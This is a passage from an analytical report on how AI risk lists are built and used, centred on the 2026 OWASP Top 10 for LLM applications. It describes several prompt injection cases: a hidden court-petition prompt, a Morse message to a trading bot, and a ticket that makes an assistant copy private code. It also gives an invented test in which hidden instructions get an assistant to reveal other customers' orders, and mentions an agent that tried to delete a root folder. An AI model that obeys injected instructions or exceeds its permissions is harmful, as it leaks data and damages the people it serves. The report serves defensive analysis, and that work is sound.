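There are also good reasons not to rank failures by severity. How much harm a failure does depends on the product. False output matters little in an app that suggests films, but it can be fatal in one that suggests drug doses. A national ranking would have to average over both, and the average might suit neither developer. The data would also be weak, because incident counts depend heavily on which failures journalists can see. If the ranking used precise numbers, readers who never look at the method could miss that weakness.

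*CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) argues that practitioners are aware of AI risks but have no way to prioritize them. It notes that neither the AI Incident Database nor AVID has a structured scoring mechanism, and that NIST's Risk Management Framework has no formal method for quantifying risk. In its example, an engineer can't tell whether a chatbot's false statements are more dangerous than a recommendation system's gradual loss of accuracy.

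Their score multiplies likelihood by impact, then adjusts for context, governance, technical exposure, deployment and the risk left after defenses. They built it by sorting more than 1,200 recorded incidents into 29 groups of vulnerability. Adjusting for context is sensible because it lets the film app and the medical app get different scores. But failures that rarely reach the incident databases would also be hard to see in a scheme built from them, and the adjustments can't supply the missing cases.

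Readers can infer a ranking from a list that isn't ranked. NIST lists generative AI risks alphabetically, so chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons come first. If NIST had called the category "weapons of mass destruction", it would have come last. A reader who misses the note about alphabetical order could take either position as a judgment about danger.

Huwyler concluded from incident counts that misuse and unreliable outputs dominate "operational reality", but acknowledges that bias and gradual loss of accuracy probably had low counts because companies don't disclose such failures. If that is right, the figures show what dominates public reports, and a company could be wrong to move money away from checking its hiring software for bias based on these counts.

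A decision tree can help readers set priorities without giving everyone the same ranking. OWASP is working with outside partners to apply an existing decision-tree method, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, to agents. Users answer questions about their own situation and get a decision about what to fix instead of a numerical score. Two companies with the same flaw can reach different decisions, for example if only one has connected its agent to customer records.

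## Whether the 2026 OWASP ranking follows the evidence

OWASP's 2026 list for LLM applications only partly follows the incident record. Sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency rank near the top in both the vote and the incident record. Ranking by incidents alone would move misinformation from seventh to near the top and drop prompt injection from first to outside the top ten. OWASP's explanation for prompt injection is that developers defend against it so heavily that few successful attacks reach the record. This could be true, but the incident counts can't confirm it.

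### How OWASP combined votes and incidents

OWASP (2026) dates the list August 3. Steve Wilson led the work with Rock Lambros, as Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is*, reports. ReversingLabs describes the method:

1. The project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms.
2. It built classifiers, programs that read each record and assign it to a category.
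3. The classifiers found 6,639 records with enough detail to sort, about 86% of the total.
4. The project combined the result with the practitioners' vote. The vote had three-quarters of the weight and the incidents had one-quarter.

Press accounts call all 7,714 records incidents, but vulnerability databases list flaws, many of which never harm anyone. EchoLeak has a CVE number, so it could be among the 7,714 even though Microsoft said it had affected no customers. In ordinary software, the weaknesses researchers report most often are quite different from those attackers exploit most often, and the same may be true of AI.

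Neither ReversingLabs nor Invicti names the databases or says how many records came from each. The AI Incident Database had about 1,600 incidents at the end of July 2026. If that was the database of harms, it supplied at most about a fifth of the records, and probably less, because many of its incidents involve driverless cars and other systems that aren't language models. In that case, the incident part of the ranking would mostly measure which flaws researchers find and report.

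The two accounts also give no error rate for the classifiers. Prompt injection could miss the top ten on incidents only if OWASP sorted the records into at least eleven categories. With eleven, the average category would hold about 600 records. Classifiers that were right 90% of the time would still put about 660 records in the wrong category, and another 1,075 records had too little detail to sort. Errors of that size could easily change the middle of the ranking, where counts may be close together, but they are less likely to explain a very wide gap.

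### What moved between 2025 and 2026

| Entry (2026 name) | 2025 rank | 2026 rank | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | None |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | None |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 | Up 3 |
| Supply chain | 3 | 4 | Down 1 |
| Data and model poisoning | 4 | 5 | Down 1 |
| Unbounded consumption | 10 | 6 | Up 4 |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | Up 2 |
| Hidden context exposure | 7 | 8 | Down 1 |
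| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | 9 | Down 1 |
| Improper output handling | 5 | 10 | Down 5 |

Unbounded consumption rose four places and excessive agency rose three, although Invicti calls excessive agency's rise the "biggest climb on the list". Improper output handling moved the most, falling five places.

Eight of the ten entries changed rank, but the six other than excessive agency, unbounded consumption, misinformation and improper output handling kept their 2025 order relative to each other. Supply chain, for example, fell from third to fourth only because excessive agency passed it.

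Unbounded consumption climbed the most in the ranking, and its rise seems to owe more to the voters than to the incidents. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP attributed the rise to the problem's resource demands and costs. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that one request to an agent can set off dozens or hundreds of operations, each of which may cost money. An agent stuck in a loop can use up a company's budget without any attacker. Practitioners who pay those bills have good reason to worry, but a company is unlikely to report a large bill to an incident database.

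### Where voters and incidents agreed

According to Infosecurity Magazine, practitioners' view of sensitive information disclosure closely matches the incident evidence. Invicti describes this entry as the only one where the two fully agree.

In OWASP's announcement, Michael Bargury of Zenity said instead that expert judgment and the record "agree most clearly" on excessive agency. Both descriptions could be right if disclosure had the same rank in the vote and the incidents, while excessive agency rose in both.

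Agreement between the vote and the incident data is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the two aren't independent. Voters read about AI failures in the news, and incident databases collect many of the same stories. OWASP based the 2025 edition on judgment, and Wilson attributed disclosure's rise in that edition to repeated leaks. A leak that made headlines could therefore have influenced the 2026 ranking through both the vote and the incident count.

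The case for moving excessive agency up is still good. Jeremy London of Keeper Security told ReversingLabs that most LLM applications were chat interfaces or single-step tools when OWASP first made the list, but that by 2026 agents with memory, tools and permissions had become the norm. When such an agent makes a mistake, it can delete files or send emails.

Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, disagrees with the ranking. He argues that an AI system needs considerable freedom to find and repair its own security gaps, so restricting it for safety could leave a company less secure. This is mainly an objection to restriction as a remedy. If agents often do damage, the risk is large even if the best response is to improve them. But his argument does reveal a limit of incident counts, since no database records the attacks that agents prevented because they had broad permissions.

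### Misinformation

Voters ranked misinformation near the bottom, but it ranks near the top in the incident data. OWASP writes that when a model's output drives a decision or triggers other software, "a wrong answer turns into a wrong action". The incidents show this happening more often than the vote suggests. Invicti attributes the gap to practitioners who still judge the risk by how people used language models in the past, and thinks the category's two-place rise is "probably still conservative".

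The voters may also have ranked misinformation low because they considered it someone else's job. Most are security specialists, and a chatbot can invent a refund policy without anyone attacking it. If they did, the ranking reflects how companies divide responsibilities more than how dangerous misinformation is.

The count may also be too high relative to the counts for other risks, because false output is unusually easy for outsiders to see. A lawyer who files invented citations leaves them in a public court record, whereas a company may never notice that a hidden instruction caused a leak.

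The classifiers could also have confused misinformation with deliberate deception. The AI Incident Database contains many deepfake incidents, in which a person uses an AI system to deceive others and the system works as intended. Counting those incidents as misinformation would have inflated the category with cases that no developer of LLM applications could have prevented.

A count also doesn't measure how much damage each incident does. In Invicti's example, a false bug report takes three hours of an engineer's time. Misinformation could be the most common entry and still do less damage in total than a rarer one.

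### The weighting calculation

OWASP's weights don't explain by themselves how prompt injection stayed first. The simplest way to combine the two orders is to average the ranks:

Score = 0.75 × vote rank + 0.25 × incident rank

The lowest score wins. Prompt injection was first in the vote, and its best possible incident rank outside the top ten is eleventh. If disclosure was second in both, the scores would be:

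Prompt injection: 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5

Disclosure: 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 2.0

Disclosure would rank first. The table extends this reconstruction to two more entries. Except for prompt injection's vote rank, all the vote and incident ranks are assumptions chosen to fit the published descriptions.

| Entry | Vote rank | Incident rank | Weighted score | Published rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 2 |
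| Excessive agency | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 3 |
| Prompt injection | 1 | 11 or lower | 3.5 or more | 1 |
| Misinformation | 9 | 1 | 7.0 | 7 |

Averaging ranks gives a plausible result for misinformation, whose incidents improve its score by two points. The same method should have worsened prompt injection's score by at least two and a half points, putting it third at best. Prompt injection would stay first under this formula only if its incident rank were fourth or better, or if incidents had less than a tenth of the weight.

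OWASP must therefore have done something else. It may have averaged scores instead of ranks, which would let a large lead in the vote outweigh a poor incident count. Suppose each measure runs from 0 to 100, prompt injection gets 100 from the voters and 5 from the incidents, and disclosure gets 65 and 90:

Prompt injection: 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 5 = 76.25

Disclosure: 0.75 × 65 + 0.25 × 90 = 71.25

Prompt injection ranks first, but disclosure would have taken its place with a score of 78.75 if the voters had given it 75. With these weights, a risk that leads another by more than a third of the scale in the vote will rank above it regardless of the incident data. Such a lead is possible only if the ballot allows it, and the 2024 ballot, on which people chose ten risks out of twelve, would probably have produced much smaller differences.

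Alternatively, OWASP may have limited how far the incidents could move an entry. The project's leaders said that a quarter of the weight is enough to shift an entry "by a tier" when perception and evidence differ widely. But if the top tier includes several entries, a shift of one tier should have moved prompt injection out of first place.

Finally, OWASP may have used its own judgment, either by raising prompt injection's incident score to account for attacks that defenses stop or by making an exception at the end. Invicti's account offers some support for this because it calls misinformation's gap the widest on the list, even though prompt injection's drop from first to eleventh or lower is at least ten places. That description makes more sense if OWASP had already adjusted prompt injection's incident rank, but it could just be loose wording.

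The published accounts conflict on what determined the ranking. According to ReversingLabs, a three-quarters to one-quarter weighting determines every final ranking, but Invicti calls the defense effect the main reason that prompt injection holds the top spot. The defense effect would have been unnecessary if the weights alone had put prompt injection first, and if it was necessary, the incidents effectively had no influence on which entry came first. Publishing both scores for each entry would settle the question.

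### The defense effect

OWASP's report explains prompt injection's low count in one sentence: teams fight it hard, so fewer "clean exploits" reach public databases, and the count understates the risk. The argument needs five premises:

1. Attackers often try prompt injection.
2. Developers defend against it more heavily than against most other risks.
3. Their defenses prevent most of the harm that these attempts would otherwise cause.
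4. Attempts that cause no harm don't reach the databases.
5. A risk's rank should reflect the harm it would do without those defenses.

Attackers sometimes try prompt injection, as they did with the hidden prompt in the Brazilian court petition and the Morse code message to a trading bot. Neither the quotations from OWASP's report nor the press accounts of it give figures for how often they try.

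Developers have probably also put a lot of work into defending against prompt injection, which has been first on OWASP's list since 2023, and many security companies sell protection against it. But OWASP's sentence is about "mature teams", and many companies that deploy chatbots don't have one. Attacks on those companies should succeed often, and some should reach the record. If few do, good defenses at other companies can't be the whole explanation.

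The claim that defenses work well somewhat conflicts with the rest of the list. OWASP tells developers to assume that attackers will eventually fool the model. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. Poireault (2026) reported in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* that OWASP's Ariel Fogel called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" in June. Invicti calls instructions hidden in images, audio or video a "mostly undefended" route, so effective defenses can't explain why few of those attacks appear in the record.

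These statements are compatible if "defense" includes limits on what a fooled model can do. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which makes login software, gave the example of an agent that can reach one record instead of a whole database. An attacker may fool that agent every day without causing an incident that anyone would report. The defense effect is therefore more convincing for such limits than for filters that try to spot malicious prompts.

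Databases of harm, such as the AI Incident Database, generally exclude attacks that a system's own safeguards stop. Vulnerability databases can still include heavily defended weaknesses, because a researcher who gets past a product's defenses can report the flaw even if no criminal has used it. SQL injection has had a reliable fix for decades, yet it ranks second in the CWE Top 25, which is based on reported flaws. If most of OWASP's records came from vulnerability databases, heavy defense would explain less of the low count.

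The last premise concerns what the ranking is for. A low count of prompt injection incidents is no reason for a company to remove its defenses, but it could be a reason to spend additional time on something else. Similarly, few children catch measles in countries where almost everyone has had the vaccine. It would be foolish to stop vaccinating because the count is low, but a health ministry with extra money might reasonably spend it on another disease.

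OWASP applies this argument to prompt injection, but developers also defend against stolen data and poisoned models. Without an estimate of how much harm each set of defenses prevents, correcting only one category favors that category.

The explanation is also hard to disprove from counts alone, because a high count would have supported first place by showing many attacks, and a low count supports it too if it shows that defenses are working. OWASP describes the 2026 edition as "testing that community expertise" against real incidents, but it hasn't said what number of prompt injection incidents would have counted against the vote.

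### Other explanations for the low count

Classifiers may have filed prompt injection incidents under their consequences. OWASP's diagram shows prompt injection as a way into a system and disclosure as an impact, and news stories usually describe the impact. In the support-ticket attack that NTTデータ先端技術 quotes from the list, an injected instruction makes an employee's assistant copy private code. If only one category were allowed, disclosure or excessive agency would be a reasonable label for that attack.

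A modest amount of this kind of mislabeling would change the result. Suppose, for illustration, that OWASP's classifiers put 1,200 records under disclosure, 900 under excessive agency and 200 under prompt injection. If 20% of the records in the first two groups began with an injected instruction, the true count for prompt injection would be 620, more than three times the recorded count. Its low rank would then be mainly a result of labeling rather than developers' defenses.

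Under-reporting is another possible explanation for prompt injection's rank, but it affects every category, so it would have to affect prompt injection more than most. This is plausible because hidden text leaves little trace unless a company keeps the text its model processed, and the CVE system is a poor fit for a weakness that all language models share. Companies without mature security teams are also the least likely to notice an attack. Under-reporting could therefore explain why the databases aren't full of successful injections against poorly defended companies.

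Or practitioners may overrate the risk. Prompt injection is famous and easy to demonstrate, and many companies sell products against it. Criminals who want a company's data may do just as well with a stolen password. In that case, the low count would be roughly right, and the voters would have confused how easy an attack is to demonstrate with how much harm it does.

This last explanation might stop being true. Pete Pickerill, a co-founder of the software company Liquibase, told ReversingLabs that every tool an AI system connects to is another possible entry point. As companies give agents more access, attackers gain more from a successful prompt injection, and criminals who ignored the technique in 2025 may start using it. A practitioner ranking risks for the year ahead could therefore sensibly place prompt injection higher than past incidents alone would justify.

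The explanations can also be true together. Defenses might stop half the attacks while classifiers file most of the rest under disclosure. How much each contributes matters for the ranking.

### What data would tell them apart

| Explanation | What researchers should find if it is true |
|---|---|
| Defenses stop the attacks | Many attempts, with far more success against weak defenses than strong ones |
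| Incidents are filed under their consequences | Many disclosure and excessive agency cases that began with an injected instruction |
| Victims don't notice or report attacks | Many successful attacks in companies' private logs but not in public databases |
| Practitioners overrate the risk | Few attempts, even against weak defenses, or little harm when attempts succeed |

Estimating how many attacks succeed requires the number of attempts as well as the success rate. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 companies, 900 have strong defenses that stop 99.5% of attacks and 100 have weak defenses that stop 70%. If criminals attacked each company 100 times a year, 450 attacks would succeed against the well-defended companies and 3,000 against the others. The weakly defended companies, a tenth of the group, would suffer 87% of the successful attacks.

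If criminals attack each company only once a year, the percentages and the quality of the defenses stay the same, but the number of successful attacks falls from 3,450 to about 35. Only the larger number of attempts would justify calling prompt injection a major risk that developers are holding off.

Evidence from 2025 supports the idea that a system's design strongly affects how often attacks succeed. When Microsoft's red team attacked an email assistant, a small change to the assistant's instructions more than doubled the attack's success rate. But the testers chose the target and the attack, so the result doesn't show how often criminals attempt such attacks.

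Companies that run AI assistants hold much of the missing data. They can count the suspicious instructions their filters catch, though filters also flag harmless text and miss the best attacks. They could measure how often such instructions work by planting harmless ones in documents and checking whether the assistant follows them. OWASP could ask contributors for both figures, broken down by type of defense, as its web project already collects test results from security companies.

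Checking for mislabeled cases would be easier because OWASP already has the records. Two people could separately read a few hundred cases filed under disclosure and excessive agency and note the earliest known cause of each. If few began with an injected instruction, OWASP could rule out mislabeling as the main reason for the low count.

### Harm and exposure

Even perfectly labeled counts would reflect both how dangerous a system is and how much people use it. Mengesha and colleagues try to separate the two in their study of chatbots and self-harm. They distinguish harm, meaning what happened to people, from exposure, meaning the number of opportunities for harm to happen. In their study, those opportunities are conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it.

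They estimated harm by judging how many instances each matching record in the AI Incident Database represented, and exposure from figures on chatbot use.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching records | 2 | 12 | 6 times as many |
| Estimated exposure (conversations) | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Records per million conversations | 0.8 | 3.0 | 3.6 times as many |

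The last row divides the first by the second. It shows that growing exposure accounts for only part of the rise in records. The conversations may also have become more dangerous, or journalists, families and lawyers may have become quicker to connect a death with a chatbot. The numbers are so small that one more record in 2024 would have made the increase fourfold instead of sixfold.

A count of records can also badly understate the number of people affected. The 12 records for 2025 represented an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 instances of harm, a range too wide for the final digits to mean much.

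A quarter of the weight in OWASP's ranking comes from a count of records, so it has both problems. A record of a flaw that hurt nobody would count as much as a record of a leak that affected a million customers, unless OWASP weighted records by the size of the harm, which the published accounts don't mention.

Excessive agency could have risen because companies ran more agents, without any single agent becoming more dangerous. Suppose companies ran 10,000 agents in 2025 and 60,000 in 2026, and recorded incidents rose from 100 to 300. The total tripled, but the rate fell from one incident per 100 agents to one per 200. The total would matter to an insurer that covers the whole market, while a developer deciding whether to deploy one agent would care more about the rate.

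The same reasoning applies to misinformation. Any answer from any language model can be wrong, so misinformation can occur in nearly every use of an LLM application. Excessive agency can occur only when the model has tools, and vector weaknesses only when the application searches documents. Misinformation could have the most incidents only because it has the most opportunities to occur.

For prompt injection, exposure is the number of times a model reads text that an outsider could have written. That number has surely grown as assistants have gained access to email, web pages and shared documents. If recorded incidents have stayed low while exposure has grown, the rate per opportunity has fallen, which could be due to better defenses or to a lack of interest among attackers. Dividing incidents by exposure would make the comparison between categories fairer, but researchers would still need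 to count attempts to distinguish these explanations.

### Why only a quarter

OWASP's leaders defend the low weight for incidents by saying that the list is a consensus product and that a single noisy year of data could wrongly override practitioners' collective judgment. They want incidents to be able to move an entry when practitioners' beliefs differ greatly from the evidence, without letting imperfect data rewrite the list.

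The worry about noise is reasonable because the classifiers may make mistakes, the records mix flaws with harms, and public databases miss most of what happens inside companies. A list based only on this first set of incidents would have left out prompt injection, and few security specialists would have trusted it. Calling the list a consensus product is a weaker defense, because it describes how OWASP makes the list but gives no reason to think the consensus is right.

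Giving incidents one-quarter of the weight also has large effects that aren't obvious from the finished list. In the reconstruction that averages ranks, disclosure overtakes prompt injection once incidents have more than a tenth of the weight, and misinformation overtakes prompt injection at about 44%. A project that weighted incidents and votes equally would therefore have ranked misinformation above prompt injection.

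Using one weight for the incident data across all ten entries is also hard to justify, because the data are much better for some entries than for others. Leaks often come to light, so the count for disclosure deserves some trust. The count for prompt injection deserves less, because OWASP believes that most attacks go unrecorded. The project could weight each entry's incident data by quality, provided it set the weights before seeing the results. Otherwise, its leaders could discount the data for any entry where the data conflicted with the vote.

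## What developers do with the lists

A list of AI risks can influence developers' work to four degrees:

1. **Citation:** someone names an entry, for example to explain why a problem matters.
2. **Mapping:** a company matches the entry to a control that it has or should have.
3. **Testing:** someone turns the entry into tests and runs them on a product.
4. **Change:** a developer builds or buys something different because of the entry.

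There is less evidence that people use the lists than that they download them. OWASP reported more than 10,000 downloads of the 2026 LLM list in its first 48 hours, which shows interest but not that anyone read the list or acted on it. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, write that organizations use the list to decide which risks get a control, a test case or a line in an audit. They lead the list project and are in a good position to know, but they give no figures.

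### Citing and mapping

Citations of the lists are easy to find, especially in research on prompt injection. *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (2025) proposes placing a few special tokens before a model's input to make the model more resistant, and mentions in its introduction that OWASP ranks prompt injection first. *Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors* (2026) also cites the ranking. The ranking is a convenient way to justify a research topic, but these researchers might well have chosen the same topic without it.

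Microsoft's Security Response Center also cites the ranking, according to *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026). It advises developers to isolate untrusted text, block unapproved outgoing data and use several layers of defense. The center reportedly calls indirect prompt injection one of the most prevalent techniques in real incidents, which is hard to reconcile with its low rank in OWASP's records. Both could be right, since Microsoft receives reports that never become public.

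Mapping the listed risks to controls takes more work. MITRE's ATLAS suggests mitigations, but Chang and colleagues note that it doesn't prescribe controls or governance practices, so a company has to combine it with other frameworks. OWASP's crosswalk is meant to help. For example, a bank that already undergoes security audits can look up excessive agency, find the matching access-control requirement in a framework it uses, and assign the risk to the team that handles that requirement.

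A bank that matches the listed risks to its existing controls doesn't have to set up a separate process for AI. But it could match excessive agency to an access policy it wrote for human employees ten years ago, and mark the risk as covered without checking what its AI agents can do. A completed crosswalk between risks and controls is therefore weak evidence that anyone has changed a product.

Thoughtworks (2026), a technology consultancy, argues for a common vocabulary because it has found that teams without one often overlook security risks or reduce them to "a checkbox exercise". In April it put ATLAS in the "Assess" category of its Technology Radar. That category is for tools worth exploring and ranks below "Trial" and "Adopt".

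### Prompt injection, from list to purchase

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), a set of security tests from Meta, provides one of the clearest links between a ranking and a test. It notes that OWASP ranks prompt injection first and concludes that measuring models' susceptibility to it is "therefore of great interest". Meta ran the text-based tests on Llama 3 and released both these and image-based tests for others to use. *Benchmarking LLAMA Model Security Against OWASP Top 10 For LLM Applications* (2026) bases a benchmark on the whole OWASP list.

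Developers can also use ready-made tools. Garak provides reusable sets of attacks. Promptfoo runs tests from a configuration file and offers collections named after OWASP and ATLAS entries. PyRIT is more flexible, but *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) notes that its users have to know which attacks suit their target and how to combine them. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes how Microsoft's red team, which built PyRIT, works from its own classification of vulnerabilities. A team can therefore use a testing tool heavily without following OWASP.

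In this invented example, a shop has an assistant that reads documents from customers and can look up orders:

1. **List:** the shop's security lead reads OWASP's entry on prompt injection.
2. **Test:** the lead hides an instruction to reveal other people's orders in 200 documents. The assistant obeys 24 times, an attack success rate of 12%.
3. **Purchase:** the shop buys a filter, such as Microsoft's Prompt Shields or Akamai's Firewall for AI. In a second test, 6 of the 200 attacks succeed, or 3%.
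4. **Limit:** the shop changes the assistant's permissions so that it can open only the orders of the customer it is serving.

The filter stops three-quarters of the attacks that used to work, but an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 3% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is:

1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

After the fourth step, an attacker may still fool the assistant but can't use it to read other customers' orders. A tester who reported only the fall from 12% to 3% would miss the most important improvement. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) similarly argues that testers in the field concentrate on how models behave and neglect how they work inside applications.

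The success rate is also less precise than it looks. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* warns that the rate can change from one session to the next, and that attacks have to suit the product. A bank's chatbot might resist generic attacks but fail against ones about loans and accounts.

A company could buy protection against prompt injection and still be open to attacks that begin with one. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) studied prompts that make a model produce a classic web attack, such as a harmful database command. Guardrails AI, a toolkit of ready-made checks, has several for prompt injection in general, but they didn't directly apply to most of these attacks. Only its check for database commands did.

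A list may not be the reason a vendor developed a product, even when the vendor ties the product to one of its entries. In Meiri's *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026* (2026), Akamai promises customers a detector for "AI reconnaissance", in which attackers question an assistant to find out what tools and permissions it has. Meiri connects the detector to hidden context exposure, the eighth entry on the 2026 list, but also writes that Akamai had already identified the risk in its own research on more than 170 AI assistants. OWASP's entry may have helped Akamai explain the product more than design it. Meiri describes the category as more prominent in 2026, although it fell one place.

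### Buyers, auditors and insurers

A large customer can ask a supplier how its product handles each entry on a list. This gives a supplier that wants the contract a reason to prepare good answers, and perhaps to fix problems first. Most public evidence of this comes from sellers. Zenity, for example, has said that buyers ask whether products map to ATLAS. Such evidence suggests that buyers ask about the lists, but not that the answers change what they buy.

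Insurers could have more influence because they can refuse cover or charge more. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 threats, drawn largely from OWASP and MITRE catalogs, with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It reports that insurers use these catalogs as evidence when assessing customers. AIUC, for example, ties its liability insurance of up to $50 million to an audit against its own standard, AIUC-1. Another example is Armilla, whose warranty for AI products also helps vendors stand out when selling to large companies.

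This uses the lists at least for mapping, and an audit may add tests. Leung and colleagues don't report whether any customer changed a product to get insurance cover. They also have no data on claims, so they can't show whether customers who follow the lists suffer fewer losses.

Insurers cover some of the listed threats and exclude others. Leung and colleagues found insurers' public positions on 461 combinations of threat and product. Insurers claimed to cover the threat in 53% of these, excluded it in 20% and were unclear in the rest. These figures come mainly from public descriptions, and the contracts may cover less. OWASP published a separate list of risks from agents' add-on skills in March 2026, but by May no insurer in the sample had updated its wording to match.

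Insurance cover also bears little relation to recorded incidents. Leung and colleagues cite a companion study of 3,054 incidents that found none involving model drift, although insurers claim that seven products cover it. They claim that only three cover deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. Drift may cause losses that no database records, because a gradual loss of accuracy rarely makes the news. Even so, the fact that insurers cover a risk is poor evidence that it is common.

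### How developers choose defenses

Business concerns seem to matter more to developers than any list. In *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers who build AI agents. Each developer rated risks from IBM's AI Risk Atlas for relevance to their own product, then ranked five of them. They prioritized risks that threatened the agent's performance, its adoption by users or a client's needs. They paid less attention to privacy and job losses, and hesitated over defenses that would delay the product or make it less valuable.

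Nineteen of the 35 developers talked about inaccurate output, and ten about attacks on the tools and data that their agents use. One company's security team had noticed a developer's agent "trying to find and delete root folder". Of the ten agent risks that came up, the Atlas didn't fully cover three: agents that break their own rules, errors that build up over many steps, and delays that do the same. These developers had evidently learned about some risks from their own products. But Lee and colleagues supplied the risks for the ranking exercise, so the interviews can't show how often developers consult a list on their own.

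A list may help more in a company with few security specialists. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tried three methods of threat modeling (a structured search for weaknesses in a design) on a small German company's system, which reads customers' emails and writes market reports. They used OWASP's 2025 list to check what the methods had missed.

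Nine of the ten categories applied to the system. Together, the three methods found threats in four of them: prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, poisoning and unbounded consumption. All three missed the other five: supply chain, improper output handling, excessive agency, system prompt leakage and misinformation. Comparing the results with the list was therefore a useful way to find gaps, even if the list is incomplete.

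Seven of the company's staff then read a report on the results. One called prompt injection "a real eye-opener" and said the team wouldn't have noticed the risk of leaks through cloud services on its own. Staff asked for short training sessions, templates such as checklists, and a connection to their work-tracking system. These are first impressions from one company, which also employed three of the study's five authors. The study shows mapping and some interest in applying the results, but it didn't follow up on whether anyone changed the product.

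*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) examined the code, tests and documentation of 157 popular open-source agent projects as of May 2026. The categories in the table overlap.

| Tests in the project | Projects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional software tests | 137 | 87.3% |
| Security or safety tests | 95 | 60.5% |
| Evaluations, benchmarks or simulated attacks | 78 | 49.7% |
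| Tests for prompt injection, jailbreaks or similar attacks | 8 | 5.1% |

Only about one project in twenty had visible tests for prompt injection or similar attacks, although prompt injection had been first on OWASP's list for almost three years. Dai and colleagues found 45 projects in which untrusted text could influence a sensitive action. About 98% of the projects that needed such tests lacked them, which would be 44 of the 45.

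Far more projects limited what an agent could do. Of the 148 that let a model's choices lead to commands on a computer, 137 had some form of approval or authorization, and 103 had sandboxing, which keeps the agent's actions inside an isolated environment. These controls help against prompt injection, but they also stop an agent from deleting the wrong folder by mistake, so their popularity doesn't show that developers were responding to OWASP.

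The study covers only public code, and its sample includes coding agents from OpenAI and Google, which may test for prompt injection elsewhere. Dai and colleagues also didn't check whether the controls work, and they found that projects often protect one route to an action but leave another less protected. Still, the low number of tests suggests that a first-place ranking isn't enough to make developers test for a risk.

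### Has the advice to limit damage changed practice?

OWASP's main advice in 2026 is to limit what a fooled model can do. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth told ReversingLabs that developers following the list should spend less of their budget on hardening the model's inputs and more on restricting what the model can access. There is no before-and-after study of whether companies have followed this recommendation.

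The advice is older than the 2026 list. In June 2025, *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* recommended minimal permissions and sandboxing. In May 2026, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* still described making models more robust as the dominant approach. It argued that developers should treat the model as an untrusted component and enforce limits outside it.

Most of the projects that Dai and colleagues examined already had such limits that month, about three months before OWASP published the list. Their figures are a good baseline for a later study. If the share of command-running projects with sandboxing rose from 70% to 85% by 2027, the list might explain the rise, but so might better tools, customer demands and widely reported attacks. To find out, researchers would need to compare projects that use the list with similar ones that don't.

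Academic prototypes have fewer limits. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) reviewed 100 papers, published between January 2023 and March 2026, on agents that do security work. Of these agents, 95% could run fully autonomously, but only 13% had a guardrail layer and 13% had any human review. Research prototypes may not need the protections of a finished product, but the lack of them is striking in work by security specialists.

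Limiting agents also has drawbacks. The IBM developers often controlled risk by restricting autonomy or giving agents simpler goals, which removed some of the reasons for building an agent. Larry Maccherone, who objected to the high rank of excessive agency, told ReversingLabs that companies will respond to the advice by adding more gates and approval steps. An employee who has to approve 200 actions a day may stop reading them, and the approval step would then stop very little, even if it looked good in an audit.

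The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that can read private data, receives untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. Removing any one of these is a less burdensome limit, and it blocks the usual route for stealing data through prompt injection. Leung and colleagues found no insurance product that expressly covered or excluded this combination, and they suggest that insurers check for it before offering cover. If insurers covered only agents without the combination, developers would have a direct reason to follow OWASP's advice.

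OWASP has also taken over the Agent Control Standard, which is meant to help developers enforce limits while an agent runs. The number of products that implement it would be a better measure of changes in practice than the number of times the list is downloaded.

### The web list as a precedent

OWASP's list for web applications shows how voluntary guidance can become nearly compulsory. Contracts with banks and card companies require businesses that handle payment cards to follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard. Version 3.2.1 of the standard required developers to address common coding flaws, including injection and cross-site scripting, and named OWASP's guide as an example of the best practices to keep up with. An online shop could therefore face penalties for ignoring problems that OWASP had publicized.

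It is unclear whether listing weaknesses has made them rarer. Cross-site scripting and SQL injection still rank first and second among reported software flaws in MITRE's CWE Top 25, more than twenty years after OWASP published its first list in 2003. But there is far more software now, and more people are looking for flaws, so the share of applications with each flaw could have fallen while the number of reports grew.

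A fall in that share wouldn't prove that the list worked, either. Popular programming frameworks now prevent many SQL injections by default, and their developers might have added this protection without the list. To isolate the list's effect, researchers would need to compare similar companies that did and didn't have to follow it, or weaknesses that barely made the top ten with those that barely missed it.

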